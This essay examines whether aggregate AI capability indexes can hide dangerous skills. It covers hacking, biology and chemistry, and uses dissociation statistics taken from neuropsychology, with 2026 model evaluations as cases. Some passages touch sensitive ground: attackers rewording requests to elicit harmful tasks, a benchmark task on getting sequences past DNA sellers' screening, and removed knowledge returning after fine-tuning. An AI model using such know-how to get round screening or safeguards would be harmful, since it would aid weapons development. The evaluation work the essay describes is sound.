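Fitting a curve instead of taking an average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all 40 tests have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and the model scores 50% on the other 39. With the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best-fitting capability value rises from 149.7 to 150.3. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro was about ten times as wide as that increase.

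An average can also reflect one kind of skill more than another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 models to the 14,042 exam questions in MMLU. The overall ranking followed accuracy in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) less closely than accuracy in other subjects. Someone who used that ranking to pick 50 models for reasoning-heavy work would miss about 11 of the right 50. The average was still a fair guide, but a separate STEM score would have been better.

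### Coverage

If no test in an index requires a skill, the index can measure that skill only indirectly, through other skills that usually go with it. Factor analysis can't fix this, because it works only with the scores researchers put in.

Adding a test for a skill may not produce a factor either. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, notes that a skill most models lack explains hardly any of the differences between them. Suppose 99 of 100 models score zero on a hacking test and the other scores 90%, although its general ability is only 0.2 standard deviations above average. Hacking and general ability then correlate at about 0.02, so the test has almost no loading on the general factor, even though the exception is obvious in the separate scores.

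A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it covers. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities it was supposed to measure and the abilities its questions did measure, by the team's own criteria. At most 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and for nine benchmarks the two lists shared none.

Some models have no aggregate score. Epoch AI gives its separate cybersecurity score to any model with enough results in that field, even one with too few results for a general ECI. Someone who followed only the general ranking would miss such a model.

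### Residual spread

Even when a skill correlates well with general ability, models with the same general score differ in that skill. The size of these differences follows from the correlation.

1. Put the skill and the general score on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call their correlation r.
2. The best straight-line prediction of a model's skill is r times its general score. Across all models, these predictions have a variance of r².
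3. The skill itself has a variance of 1, so the residuals have a variance of 1 − r² and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

If the residuals follow a bell curve, we can also work out how many models with an exactly average general score have a skill at least 1.5 standard deviations above average.

| Correlation (r) | Spread of the skill at a fixed general score | Average models with the skill at 1.5 or more |
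|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.89 | 4.6% |
| 0.68 | 0.73 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.03% |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | under 0.00001% |

These correlations are realistic. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks correlated with the ECI at a median of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. It also reported two medians for correlations between pairs of benchmarks, and the lower was 0.68. The 0.90 is probably too high for a skill outside the index, because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.68, we should expect about five of 264 models to be 1.5 standard deviations better at a skill than their general scores predict. If it is 0.90, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 13.

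These odds don't hold when developers train for one skill. The bell curve describes residuals that nobody tried to make large, but a developer who trains a model on hacking and little else creates a large residual on purpose. Similarly, the correlation between height and strength is a poor guide to how much a weightlifter of average height can lift.

Suppose the correlation is 0.90, but one in 200 otherwise average models has had special training that always raises the skill to 1.5 or more. About 0.5% of average models then have the skill, which is 18 times the share the bell curve predicts. The correlation across all models would fall by only about 0.005, which would be hard to notice. Epoch AI's caveat that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores applies to models like these.

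### How neuropsychologists test a single patient

Looking at the separate scores solves only part of the problem, because every model's scores are somewhat uneven and an evaluator has to decide which gaps are unusual. Neuropsychologists face the same decision when they compare one patient with perhaps a dozen healthy people.

Many researchers used to treat the average and standard deviation of such a small group as exact, which makes patients look more unusual than they are. In 1998 the psychologists John Crawford and David Howell popularised a corrected test:

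t = (patient's score − group average) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here n is the number of people in the comparison group and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Researchers compare the result with the t distribution, a wider version of the bell curve that allows for errors in estimating s. On the bell curve, 2.3% of people score two or more standard deviations below average. With a comparison group of five, the corrected figure is about 7%.

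To look for a dissociation, researchers need to test the gap between two scores. Crawford, Howell and the statistician Paul Garthwaite developed a version for this. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, the gap between them has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r, which gives:

t = (first score − second score) / √((2 − 2r) × (n + 1) / n)

The more strongly two scores are correlated, the less they normally differ, so a gap of a given size is more unusual.

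*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) illustrates this with a police officer who knows only that a suspect is "very unusual". Charlie has extreme scores on two measures, and Fred is fairly close to average on both. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the obvious suspect. But if they correlate at 0.90 and both of Charlie's scores are extreme in the same direction, Charlie fits the usual pattern. Fred is then the unusual one, because hardly anyone's two scores differ the way his do.

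The same thing happened with real patients. Bates and colleagues asked 157 people, nearly all with damage to the left side of the brain, to name objects and actions. The two scores correlated at 0.84. If the scores had been unrelated, about nine patients should have scored at least one standard deviation above average on one task and at least one below on the other, but nobody did. They then drew an ellipse around the typical combinations of scores, sized to contain 90% of patients, and found that ten patients fell outside it.

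An ellipse that contains 90% of a group leaves 10% outside by design, or about 16 of the 157, so those ten patients are not evidence of separate systems for nouns and verbs. The ellipse only identifies people to test further, and Bates and colleagues say that other evidence, such as the site of the lesion, is needed to interpret a gap. They had already used the method this way with 30 patients who had aphasia. It identified one with a rare difficulty in recognising sounds, which further testing confirmed.

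The patients' scores did not always fit the bell curve either. Among 130 patients tested on understanding and repeating sentences, Bates and colleagues expected six or seven to fall outside the ellipse on each side. Seven were unusually good at repeating compared with understanding, and none showed the opposite pattern. Bates and colleagues thought most such imbalances in their data were due to chance, but that some could be real, because the layout of the brain's blood vessels makes some strokes much more common than others. Developers' choices about what to train could make the residuals of AI models lopsided in the same way.

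### An invented AI case

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator compares a new model, X, with 20 other recent models.

| | Average of the 20 models | Standard deviation | Model X | Model X in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index | 150 | 5 | 151 | +0.2 |
| Cyber test | 40% | 15 points | 64% | +1.6 |

Neither score is remarkable alone. X's general score is almost average, and about 7% of comparable models would do at least as well on the cyber test. The gap of 1.4 between the two scores is more interesting.

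- If the scores normally correlate at 0.90, t is 1.4 / √(0.2 × 1.05), or about 3.1.
- If they normally correlate at 0.68, t is 1.4 / √(0.64 × 1.05), or about 1.7.

With 20 comparison models, chance alone produces a t beyond 2.1 in either direction about 5% of the time. The gap is therefore good evidence of an unusual profile if the correlation is 0.90, but not if it is 0.68.

This calculation slightly exaggerates both results because it treats the standard deviations of 5 and 15 as known, when the evaluator estimated them from 20 models. Crawford and Garthwaite later developed a more exact test that corrects for this and lowers the two values to about 2.9 and 1.6. A gap this large would therefore occur by chance about 1% of the time at the higher correlation and 12% at the lower one.

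The gap can also be large because a model's general score is unusually low, so an evaluator who cares only about danger might prefer to test whether the cyber score is high for a model with that general score. At a correlation of 0.90, the predicted cyber score is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and X's actual score of 1.6 gives a t of about 3.1. At a correlation of 0.68, t is about 1.9, still just short of the usual cut-off.

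A strong general factor therefore makes a specially trained model easier to detect, provided someone measures the skill. Suppose training adds two standard deviations to a model's hacking skill and changes nothing else. An evaluator who looked only at the hacking score, and accepted false alarms for 5% of ordinary models, would catch about 64% of the specially trained models, even with an unlimited comparison group. Natural differences between models would hide the rest. If the evaluator used the gap instead, and the correlation was 0.90, they would catch almost all of the specially trained models.

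The choice of comparison models matters too. Bates and colleagues warn that healthy adults score close to 100% on many tests for patients, so their scores vary too little to give a meaningful correlation. An evaluator would have the opposite problem if all 20 comparison models scored zero on the cyber test. The standard deviation would be zero, so the evaluator couldn't divide by it, even though a score of 64% would obviously be important.

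### Profiles, separate indexes and task demands

The simplest remedy is to publish the profile of separate scores. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) converts results into bands from 0 to 4 and reports eight dimensions separately, each with an uncertainty range, because one total could hide weak safety behind strong capability. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates each model's proficiency at individual skills by combining its scores on the questions with a table of the skills each question requires. This lets a benchmark that mixes several skills contribute to several scores. But neither method can measure a skill that none of its questions require.

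Another option is to publish an index for each field, as Epoch AI does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Each index is still an average of some kind, so it can still dilute a skill, though to a lesser degree. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives engineering knowledge only 30% of the weight in its Engineering Index, with the rest going to science, reasoning, coding and office work. A 60-point gain in engineering knowledge would raise that index by 18 points, which is easy to notice, but a model could also gain 18 points without knowing any more engineering.

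A multi-axis index estimates several abilities for each model at once. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are how much weight each ability has on that benchmark. The formula can describe two models that each beat the other on one test, which no single scale can do. It would fit the invented Models A and B exactly, with one high on the first ability and the other high on the second.

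Estimating extra abilities requires much more data. Ho and colleagues had an average of about seven scores per model, which is not many for estimating four abilities. The scores also don't determine a unique set of abilities. Someone could replace "mathematics" and "coding" with "both together" and "the difference between them" and fit the data equally well.

The ADeLe Team presents its approach, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), as better than both factor analysis and the ECI. The team first chose 18 broad abilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, and wrote a scale for how much of each a task demands. Every question then gets a level on each scale. By plotting a model's success rate against these levels, researchers can see where the model starts to fail. For example, a model might answer most questions that need level 2 reasoning but few that need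 level 4.

Because the levels have fixed meanings, a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested. An ability could therefore show up even if only one model had it. The profiles also predict results on new kinds of task. When researchers paired a question that a model had answered correctly with one that it had not, the method gave the first a higher chance of success in 73% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

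That is good evidence that the profiles contain useful information, but it covers only 15 models, the newest from early 2025. None of the 18 abilities is skill at breaking into networks, so ADeLe has to predict that skill from broader ones. This should work for a model that hacks well because it reasons well and knows a lot about computers. A model specially trained in hacking could do much better than its profile predicts, and nobody would know until someone tested it on hacking tasks.

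### What it costs to look at every skill

The more skills an evaluator examines, the more gaps will appear by chance. Bates and colleagues note that many healthy people's best and worst scores on parts of an intelligence test differ by two standard deviations or more. In *Estimating percentage of population exhibiting abnormally low scores and score differences*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault (2007) give a method for calculating how many people would have at least one abnormal score or gap across a set of tests.

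In the invented case, a gap as large as X's had about a 1% chance of occurring at the higher correlation, if the evaluator decided in advance to look at hacking. If they had searched 40 unrelated skills and reported the most unusual one, about a third of ordinary models would have produced a gap at least as striking. As with crossovers, the solution is to predict the gap in advance and find it again on new questions. Evaluators can retest an AI model as often as they like, which is rarely possible with a patient.

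They also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. A researcher with a theory about the brain should be strict, because a false dissociation could mislead the field. An evaluator looking for dangerous models can be more lenient, since a false alarm may mean only a few days of extra testing.

An evaluator may find few suitable comparison models, because old models are too weak and several versions of one model hardly count as separate cases. With only five comparison models instead of 20, the more exact test would give X a t of about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.90. That is below the cut-off of 2.8 for such a small group, so the same gap would no longer be statistically significant.

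All these methods fail if a score understates what the model can do. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) points out that a model's success can depend on how someone words the request, so testing a single wording doesn't show how reliably the model can do a task. Suppose a model carries out a harmful task for 30% of wordings. A test with one wording would miss this 70% of the time, but an attacker who tried ten unrelated wordings would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

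A score that understates a model's skill can also hide an unusual profile. If poor wording or refusals had lowered X's cyber score from 64% to 54%, the simple gap test would have given a t of 1.6 instead of 3.1, even at the higher correlation. The gap would stay the same if the comparison models had lost as many points, but a model with stricter safeguards may refuse more often than the others. Evaluators therefore need to try as hard as a determined attacker would to get a model to use its dangerous skills.

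## Whether dangerous skills follow general capability in current AI

An average can easily miss a dangerous skill, but this matters in practice only if such skills vary a good deal among models with similar general scores. Researchers have data on hacking and on the biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. In language models, all three skills have mostly risen with general ability. The clearest exceptions are programs built for a single scientific task, which can have a hazardous skill without any general ability.

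### Hazardous knowledge in the models of 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides general capability. One test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks.

Researchers gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variance. They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For the models whose training compute was known or estimated, they also compared the WMDP ranking with a ranking by compute.

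| WMDP questions | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues reported these figures with a minus sign because they counted a low WMDP score as safer. Their 12 ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A new test that correlated with each of them at 0.675 would correlate with their total at about 0.81. Hazardous knowledge therefore correlated with the general score at least as strongly as a new ordinary benchmark would.

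The sample makes the link look somewhat tighter than it is. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and a wide range raises every correlation. The 12 benchmarks also included a medical exam, which tests some of the same knowledge as the biology questions. Even correlations this high leave room for exceptions. By the formula for residual spread, hazardous knowledge would still vary about half as much among models with the same general score as it does across all models.

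WMDP also tests only knowledge. A model could answer questions about network security correctly and still be unable to break into a network, so newer tests require models to perform such tasks.

### Hacking and software skill in 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several recent models on ordinary and cyber benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The table gives four of the benchmarks. In PortBench, a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. In CTF-Archive, it solves hacking puzzles, and in ExploitBench, it tries to turn known weaknesses in a web browser's code into working attacks.

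| | GPQA Diamond (science) | PortBench | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 60.7% | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 80.1% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

The science scores differ by less than five points, even though Mythos Preview scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. An index of science and mathematics tests like these would have rated the four models almost equal. PortBench is a much better guide, correlating across the four models at 0.97 with the hacking puzzles and at 0.90 with ExploitBench. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, but it makes sense that hacking skill would go with programming skill, since much of the work is the same.

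Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, more than ten times the standard error of that lead. GPT-5.5 leads by 4.9 points on the puzzles, but that is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the apparent crossover between the two cyber tests could easily be chance.

GLM-5.2's general level was also a fair guide to its hacking skill. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, about six months older, and its hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, four months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got comparable results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI could not tell whether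 GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining any long task.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it first offered the model to organisations that would use it to secure their own software. If Anthropic had added only a hacking skill, the model's scores should have jumped above trend on cyber tests and stayed on trend elsewhere.

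Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in both general capability and cyber skills. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly from internal tests. Its leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an index built from about 15 cyber benchmarks. On that index, the model was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

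Five months is well within that interval, so these figures are no evidence that the model's hacking had moved ahead of its other abilities. The comparison is rough because the first trend covers only Anthropic's models, while the second also includes other companies' models.

The cyber index also has an averaging problem. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then write a program that exploits it. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but weaker evidence that it was much better at finding weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million of free use, so people may have been searching harder. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked,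 the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

An evaluator who relied on the first cyber benchmarks could also have missed the jump in exploit writing. Scores on many of those benchmarks were close to the maximum, so Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal until harder benchmarks appeared.

### The network that two OpenAI models solved

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in.

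| | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The result is still impressive, and AISI said it supported OpenAI's own rating of both models. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber skill and the two Astra models "Critical", which it defines partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction.

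Gradual improvement can take a model from failing every attempt at a task to succeeding at every one, which looks like a sudden new skill. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must get each one right on the first try, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the attack 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% will complete it 72% of the time. Tests that give credit for separate tasks show a smaller change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

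The same arithmetic explains how a general score can rise for a long time before it helps predict whether a model can complete an attack. Gemini 3 Pro held the record on Epoch AI's general index in November 2025, yet it scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 37%.

Among OpenAI's models, hacking and general ability rose together, since GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at ordinary office work as well as at hacking. The case for a dissociation rests on a comparison with Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra in general ability, so if Astra were the better hacker, the two would form a crossover, with each model ahead on one ability. No crossover has been shown yet, because AISI has published no result for any Anthropic model on Zero Energy and says only that it expects to test other companies'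 models. There may never be one on this network, because a model that also solved every run would tie with Astra, and the two would then differ only in time and cost.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, contains a better hint of an uneven profile. In the results it reviews, Astra led clearly in offensive security but came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. If independent testers confirmed this, Astra would be the best example so far of a leading model whose hacking ability exceeds what its general ability predicts. The cyber scores should be read with caution, though, because the post also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months. The newer weaknesses may be harder, or the model may have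 learned something about the older ones in training.

### Kimi K3, whose hacking lagged behind

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has the opposite profile. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind comparisons preferred Kimi K3's work on the visible parts of websites to that of every leading US model.

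Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, where the most serious kind of exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of 41 weaknesses, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5.

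Refusals can't explain the gap, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The gap might be a resource artefact, caused by task difficulty rather than a separate skill. Full control of the target is the hardest stage of ExploitBench, so a model only slightly behind the others would fail there first, just as a patient with a damaged reading system loses rare words before common ones. But task difficulty would not explain why developers preferred Kimi K3's websites. Together, the two results look like a crossover, with Kimi K3 better at designing web pages and other models better at attacking software, provided that the models best at hacking were among those it beat on web design. They don't establish a crossover between general ability and hacking, because website preference is a narrow measure of general ability.

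The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a cause. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs were mostly about general knowledge and ordinary programming, they would have raised Kimi K3's general scores without teaching it much about attacks. This remains an allegation, but the mechanism is plausible and is what we would expect if skills depend on what developers choose to train.

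The gap may also be smaller on some tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than GLM-5.2. The model also solved part of CyScenarioBench, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

### Programs with one skill

Kimi K3's general score would lead people to overestimate how well it can hack. Underestimating a skill is more worrying, and scientific programs provide the clearest examples.

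In 2022, researchers redirected a program designed to find new medicines towards harmful compounds. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and others new, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) recount in their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. These were computer predictions, and turning a listed molecule into a weapon would take much more work. But the program could not hold a conversation or pass a school exam, so no index of general capability would have included it.

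Biological design models are larger and newer systems of this kind that learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Evo 2 trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the phages they made in the laboratory were viable. Another model, ESM3, designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

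Chan and colleagues explain how far this is from designing a dangerous germ. A new sequence might not produce a working organism, and even a working one might be harmless. To cause a disaster, the organism would also have to spread between people and overcome their immunity, among other things. No published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed that it works.

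These programs resemble savants more than any chatbot does, although even a savant has some general ability. They also aren't rare. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey team examined 57 of the most advanced tools, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Language models can also get such skills from specialist software. In the ChemCrow project, researchers connected GPT-4 to chemistry programs and a robotic laboratory, and the combined system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. GPT-4's benchmark scores were the same before and after, so they didn't measure what the combined system could do.

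### From test scores to laboratory work

In biology, the gap between a model's test scores and its practical ability may matter more than the differences among its test scores. ABC-Bench (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is meant to narrow that gap by giving models practical work instead of exam questions. Its three tasks are designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot, and getting a sequence past the checks that DNA sellers run on orders.

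Biologists with a PhD or similar experience spent 175 hours on the same three tasks. Their average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, and every AI model tested beat the median expert on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the fragments task, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the robot task. The models were weakest at evading the checks, a task with no published standard procedure.

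Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming rather than biology, so part of the models' lead comes from being good at code. This is another reason to expect scores on such tasks to rise with general ability. However, the benchmark can't show how good some of the most capable models are at its most worrying task, evading the checks, because GPT-5.4 and the two newest Claude models refused every question about it. The older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none.

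Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the instructions, and a person loaded them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the tasks cover only some of the steps an attacker would need. But the model succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation, so the simulation did not overestimate its skill in this case.

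Studies of people are less alarming for physical work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Those who could use language models from mid-2025 were not significantly more successful than the others, though they got slightly further in some intermediate steps. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

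These two figures measure different things and, according to the review, shouldn't be compared directly. They still suggest that a model's knowledge helps people much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work, which depends on manual skill that is hard to convey in text. But the trial's models are more than a year old, and according to a later analysis, such trials overstate the importance of hands-on experience.

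### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Even if hazardous and general skills usually rise together, developers might still be able to remove the hazardous ones. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried this in two small models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They wanted one model that could serve different users with different skills switched off.

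1. They rebuilt 84 components of the model's feed-forward networks so that each could run at any of ten levels, with lower levels discarding more of its computation.
2. They searched for settings that lowered the score on WMDP's biology, chemistry or cyber questions but preserved fluent text and accuracy in seven ordinary exam subjects.
3. They used half of the questions for this search and kept the other half for a single final test.

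There are 10^84 possible settings, so a search is bound to find some that happen to suit the questions it uses. On the new questions in the final test, the drop in hazardous knowledge shrank by half or more, which showed that much of the apparent success was luck. The setting meant to suppress cyber knowledge made the model better at cyber questions. Settings that had seemed harmless lowered accuracy in college biology, chemistry and computer science, the ordinary subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Combining two restrictions could damage the model's general skill even when neither did so alone.

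The most likely reason cyber knowledge was the hardest to remove is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning, which the search was meant to preserve, while biological and chemical hazards depend more on particular facts. The experiment doesn't establish this, but the close match between PortBench and the hacking puzzles fits the explanation. So does Han and colleagues' lesion experiment, in which damaging any one of arithmetic, logic and code also harmed the others.

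But such small models have little cybersecurity knowledge. Vanagas and colleagues included any subject in which the model scored at least five points above guessing, so there may have been little to remove. With about 1,000 cyber questions in the final test, sampling error alone could shift a score by a point or two. The chemistry result is even less certain because it rests on only about 200 questions.

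A dangerous skill can also return after it seems to have been removed. Earlier studies found that methods for making a model "unlearn" something often suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and that further training can bring it back. Evo 2's developers instead left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest ability to recognise dangerous variants by training the model further. Vanagas and colleagues accept that their own method protects a model only while users cannot alter it, so it does not protect open-weight models.

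### How well the general score predicts each skill

For hacking, the general score is a fairly good guide to a language model's level. It placed GLM-5.2 within a few months of its measured cyber skill, and Mythos Preview was ahead of trend by similar amounts on both kinds of index. A software engineering score would probably be a better guide. But neither score would have let AISI predict that GPT-6 Astra could solve a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve on every attempt, and Kimi K3 does very well at other coding work but is far behind at writing exploits. A few months is also a long time in this field. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models released that spring beat that trend.

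A language model's general score predicts what it knows about biology and probably how well it does biology tasks on a computer. It is a much weaker predictor of whether the model could help someone succeed in a laboratory, which depends on the person, the equipment and the software connected to the model. Biological design models have no general score to predict from.

The evidence is weakest for chemistry. The correlation of 0.81 was the lowest of the three, and it comes from a multiple-choice test of models that are now more than two years old. The best-known demonstration of a chemical hazard came from a program that could not have taken that test. A low or average general score is therefore a poor reason to assume that a system is safe in chemistry, especially if it can use specialist software.

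## Using one number to set limits on AI development

The largest developers mostly do not use an aggregate score to decide which models need precautions, contrary to what the argument about hidden skills assumed. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes the safety frameworks that some of them have published. In these frameworks, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon, and then tests for them directly. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber skill is a judgement of this kind and does not depend on any general index.

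Several laws, however, use a single number, the amount of computation that went into a model, to determine whether they cover it. In November 2026, OpenAI also proposed that AI companies agree on limits based largely on one measure, perplexity.

### How perplexity works

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining alone.

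*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point, the model uses the words so far to give a probability to every possible next token, and we record the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the recorded probabilities are 1/2 for "really", 1/4 for "like" and 1/8 for "chocolate".

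1. The negative natural logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
2. Their average is 1.39. This is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss.
3. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4.

The model's average uncertainty was therefore equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because likely tokens can have short codes. The ideal code for a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits long, so the three tokens above need 1, 2 and 3 bits. A model that gave each a probability of 1/2 could store them in three bits instead of six.

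### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), starts from this equivalence. He argues that the many separate techniques that seem to advance particular AI abilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training one compressor on a very large amount of data. This is close to the "deep" explanation of the general factor. If he is right, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities, and developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

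GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. When loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability a model gives the right token rises from 37% to 47%.

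Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not improve when a model reasons at length before answering, even though the model may do much better on hard problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of text for the test. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed the enormous improvement in OpenAI's models over that time, which came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

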